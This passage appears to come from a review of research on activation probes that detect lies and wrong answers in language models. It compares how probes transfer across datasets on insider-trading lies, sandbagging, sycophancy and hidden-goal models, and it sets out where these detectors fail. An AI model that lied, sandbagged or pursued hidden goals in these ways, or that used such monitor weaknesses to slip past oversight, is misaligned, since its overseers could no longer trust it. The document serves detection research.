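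In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) made this comparison on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a probe on deception in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, the model could lie about insider trading, in one case in a report and in the other when asked to confirm what it had done. In the third, the model deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging). The probe had AUCs of 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

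The local probes used only 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The transfer gap is therefore about 0.07 for confirmations, 0.24 for reports and 0.26 for sandbagging. The full activations contain all the information in these components, so the gap comes from the direction the imported probe learned rather than from missing information.

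Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found the same pattern with Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe, trained on simple facts that the model stated under honest or deceptive instructions, had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Local probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. To find out why imported probes varied so much, the researchers trained 2,000 with different settings. The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. Picking the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average AUC to 0.797. The best single wording, chosen on separate samples, reached only 0.721.

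A local probe can learn shortcuts that work only in its own dataset, so a local AUC of 0.993 does not necessarily show that the probe detects lying. Goyal and colleagues trained some probes on only the text of the question and reply, without the model's activations or the instruction to deceive. The largest of these probes, trained on the most data, averaged an AUC of 0.86 on the kind of lie they were trained on. On wrong-choice lies, text-only probes scored between 0.41 and 0.53. Part of a transfer gap may therefore come from shortcuts that only the local probe can use.

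### Wrong answers in different subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes to predict when a language model's answer was wrong. They used six subject areas and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the mean AUC over the models.

| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on general** | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
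| **Trained on legal** | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| **Trained on financial** | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| **Trained on science** | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| **Trained on moral** | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| **Trained on code** | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Probes have a mean AUC of 0.783 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.563 on other kinds. A probe trained on general knowledge loses 0.351 in AUC when tested on code, but its transfer gap, the amount by which it trails a probe trained on code, is only 0.075 because even the code probe does badly on code. A code probe tested on general knowledge loses only 0.115 but has a transfer gap of 0.391. Probes transfer best between legal and science questions, with transfer gaps of 0.074 and 0.104.

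Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different neurons are associated with errors in different subjects. But the task also changes with the subject. The model answers factual questions in the general set, judges whether phrases are positive or negative in the financial set, and judges whether programs have a security flaw in the code set. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the subject or the task caused the loss.

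Some results for individual models were far below chance, such as 0.210 for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions. The paper attributes these to neurons that predict errors in one subject and correct answers in another. When there are only two possible answers, the cause may be simpler. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, a probe that detects "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. Small samples may also contribute, since some test sets had as few as 26 cases. With 13 right and 13 wrong answers, a useless probe's AUC has a standard error of about 0.12.

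A probe can score higher on a new dataset than on the one it was trained on, yet still do worse than a probe trained on the new dataset. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) compares probes for detecting wrong answers from Gemma 3 4B on three question-answering datasets. A probe trained on NQ-Open (general questions) had an AUC of 0.702 on that dataset and 0.809 on BioASQ (biomedical questions). But a probe trained on BioASQ had an AUC of 0.969 there, so the transfer gap was 0.160.

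Two datasets that share a task can differ in other ways that affect a detector's performance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported statements by reading the activations of a second model, the observer. The researchers trained the probes on the RAGTruth dataset and tested them on HaluEval. Depending on the observer, AUCs on HaluEval were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. On RAGTruth's own summaries, the AUCs were 0.10 to 0.17 higher.

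### When every dataset shares a template

In contrast to these results, every probe in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) had an AUC of 1.0 on all three subjects tested. Nyoma trained the probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B to distinguish lies from honest answers about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each subject.

However, all the lies came from one prompt template, which set up a fiction game for the model, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned to recognize the template. A probe that recognized only the template would also score 1.0 in every subject. Adding more subjects would not reveal the problem, because the template would still separate the lies from the honest answers in each one.

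Nyoma then added a second template, in which the model bluffs to win a game. A probe trained on one template and tested on the other had a mean AUC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. For these tests, Nyoma represented each reply by its similarity to 48 fixed prompts instead of by its raw activations, so the fall from 1.0 may not be entirely due to the new template. But these results are better evidence of a shared signal than the earlier table of perfect scores.

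The probes may also have relied on prompt length, because the lie prompts were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and retested probes across model families. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUC of a Qwen probe on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether the original probe had relied on length or the padding had disturbed Phi-3's activations.

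Researchers can also control for the wording of the replies. On Llama's denied-knowledge data, 125 of the 139 lies (0.899) and 135 of the 2,000 honest replies (0.068) are denials. A detector that flags every denial without reading any activations has an AUC of (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2, or 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore tested their detectors on the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that were all the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

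One of these detectors was the direction from the model's average activations in honest roles to its average in deceptive roles. It needed no labeled lies and transferred better across the six datasets than ordinary probes did. Its AUC was 0.912 on denied knowledge as a whole, but 0.721 on the identical replies. The lower figure is more than five standard errors above 0.5, but it is below 0.733, the 97.5th percentile for 1,000 random directions on the same replies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so even an arbitrary direction could partly separate them. An AUC of 0.5 can therefore be too low a baseline for a probe on a small dataset.

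A second direction came from comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical replies, its AUC was 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, above the random range for both. It was only slightly above this range for Qwen and not above it for Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

### Correct answers and answers the model believes

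A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct and its wrong answers to be wrong. A probe trained to detect correct answers may therefore learn to detect the model's judgement instead. Suppose a model judges 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones to be correct. A probe that detects only this judgement has an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.80. In another subject, the model still judges 80% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 70% of its wrong ones. The AUC falls to 0.55, although the probe detects the model's judgement just as accurately as before.

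Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes detect an answer's correctness or the model's own judgement of it. Four models answered math and film questions, then judged whether each answer was right. Using only confident judgements, Lu compared correct answers that the model judged wrong with wrong answers that it judged right. A probe that detects correctness should rank the correct answers higher.

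The probes instead tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers higher in all eight transfers between math and films, with AUCs for correctness between 0.13 and 0.43 on these conflicting cases. Lu had built them from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activations of wrong answers from those of correct ones.

Lu then estimated two separate directions. For the self-judgement direction, Lu calculated the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers separately for correct and wrong answers, then averaged the two results. For the correctness direction, Lu calculated the average difference between correct and wrong answers separately for endorsed and rejected answers, and again averaged the two. After transfer, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUC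 of only 0.17 to 0.44.

The difference remained when Lu adjusted for the length and likelihood of the answers, and when the directions came from comparing answers to the same question. This is strong evidence that a probe can transfer well without detecting correctness. The result doesn't show how often such a probe would fail in ordinary use, because Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and the conflicting cases are a subset of these.

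### Training on several kinds of data

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these types, but their AUCs were only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie. One was sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a *true* statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. An AUC below 0.5 is unsurprising here because the researchers had reversed the relationship between truth and the label.

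A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, even though training on one dataset may not find it. But this probe had seen examples of every kind of lie in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would recognize a new kind. Al Zami and colleagues checked this by training on five datasets and testing on the sixth. The average AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset.

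*Telling FIBS* (2026) also suggests that varied training data helps. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and tested them on language models that other researchers had trained to pursue hidden goals. The median AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe trained only on answers about which country a city is in. The probes also differed in other ways, such as where they read the activations, and the paper did not fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of variety.

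### Explaining the losses

These studies mainly report AUCs and make little use of most of the tools from earlier sections. The researchers could easily compare scores within each outcome, since this needs only the scores and labels they already have. On Llama, the AUC of Goyal and colleagues' probes fell by 0.49 between the training lies and wrong-choice lies, so by the bound given earlier, the KS distances among lies and among honest replies must add up to at least 0.49 on average. The separate distances would show whether the probes missed the new lies or raised more false alarms.

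Goyal and colleagues checked whether the activations had only changed in scale. Standardizing them with the new dataset's own averages and spreads changed the mean AUC on a test set by at most about 0.04 and a single model's AUC by up to 0.11. These changes are too small to explain most of the loss.

Reweighting would often be impossible because the datasets don't overlap. Replies in the data used to train these probes are a sentence or two long, while replies in the wrong-choice data are a single letter. Researchers would need datasets that overlap more, such as ones with the same questions and reply format but different reasons to lie.

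Ying and colleagues compared the directions of the imported and local probes, giving more weight to directions along which the test activations vary. This measure of similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between pairs of datasets, as measured by AUC. For linear probes, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. But calculating it requires a local probe, and therefore labeled examples from the new population.

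Yoo and Skapars came closest to tracing the loss to particular features. They searched the role-playing data's 100 principal components for the subset that worked best on each new dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights to the role-playing data. The chosen subsets had 14 or 15 components on average and raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. This suggests that the other components had made the probe perform worse on the new data, although the search used labels from that data.

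They also tried to choose components without those labels. A language model read the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast between them would apply in other settings. The 19 components it rated highest raised the AUC to 0.881 on the reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not improve on using all the activations.
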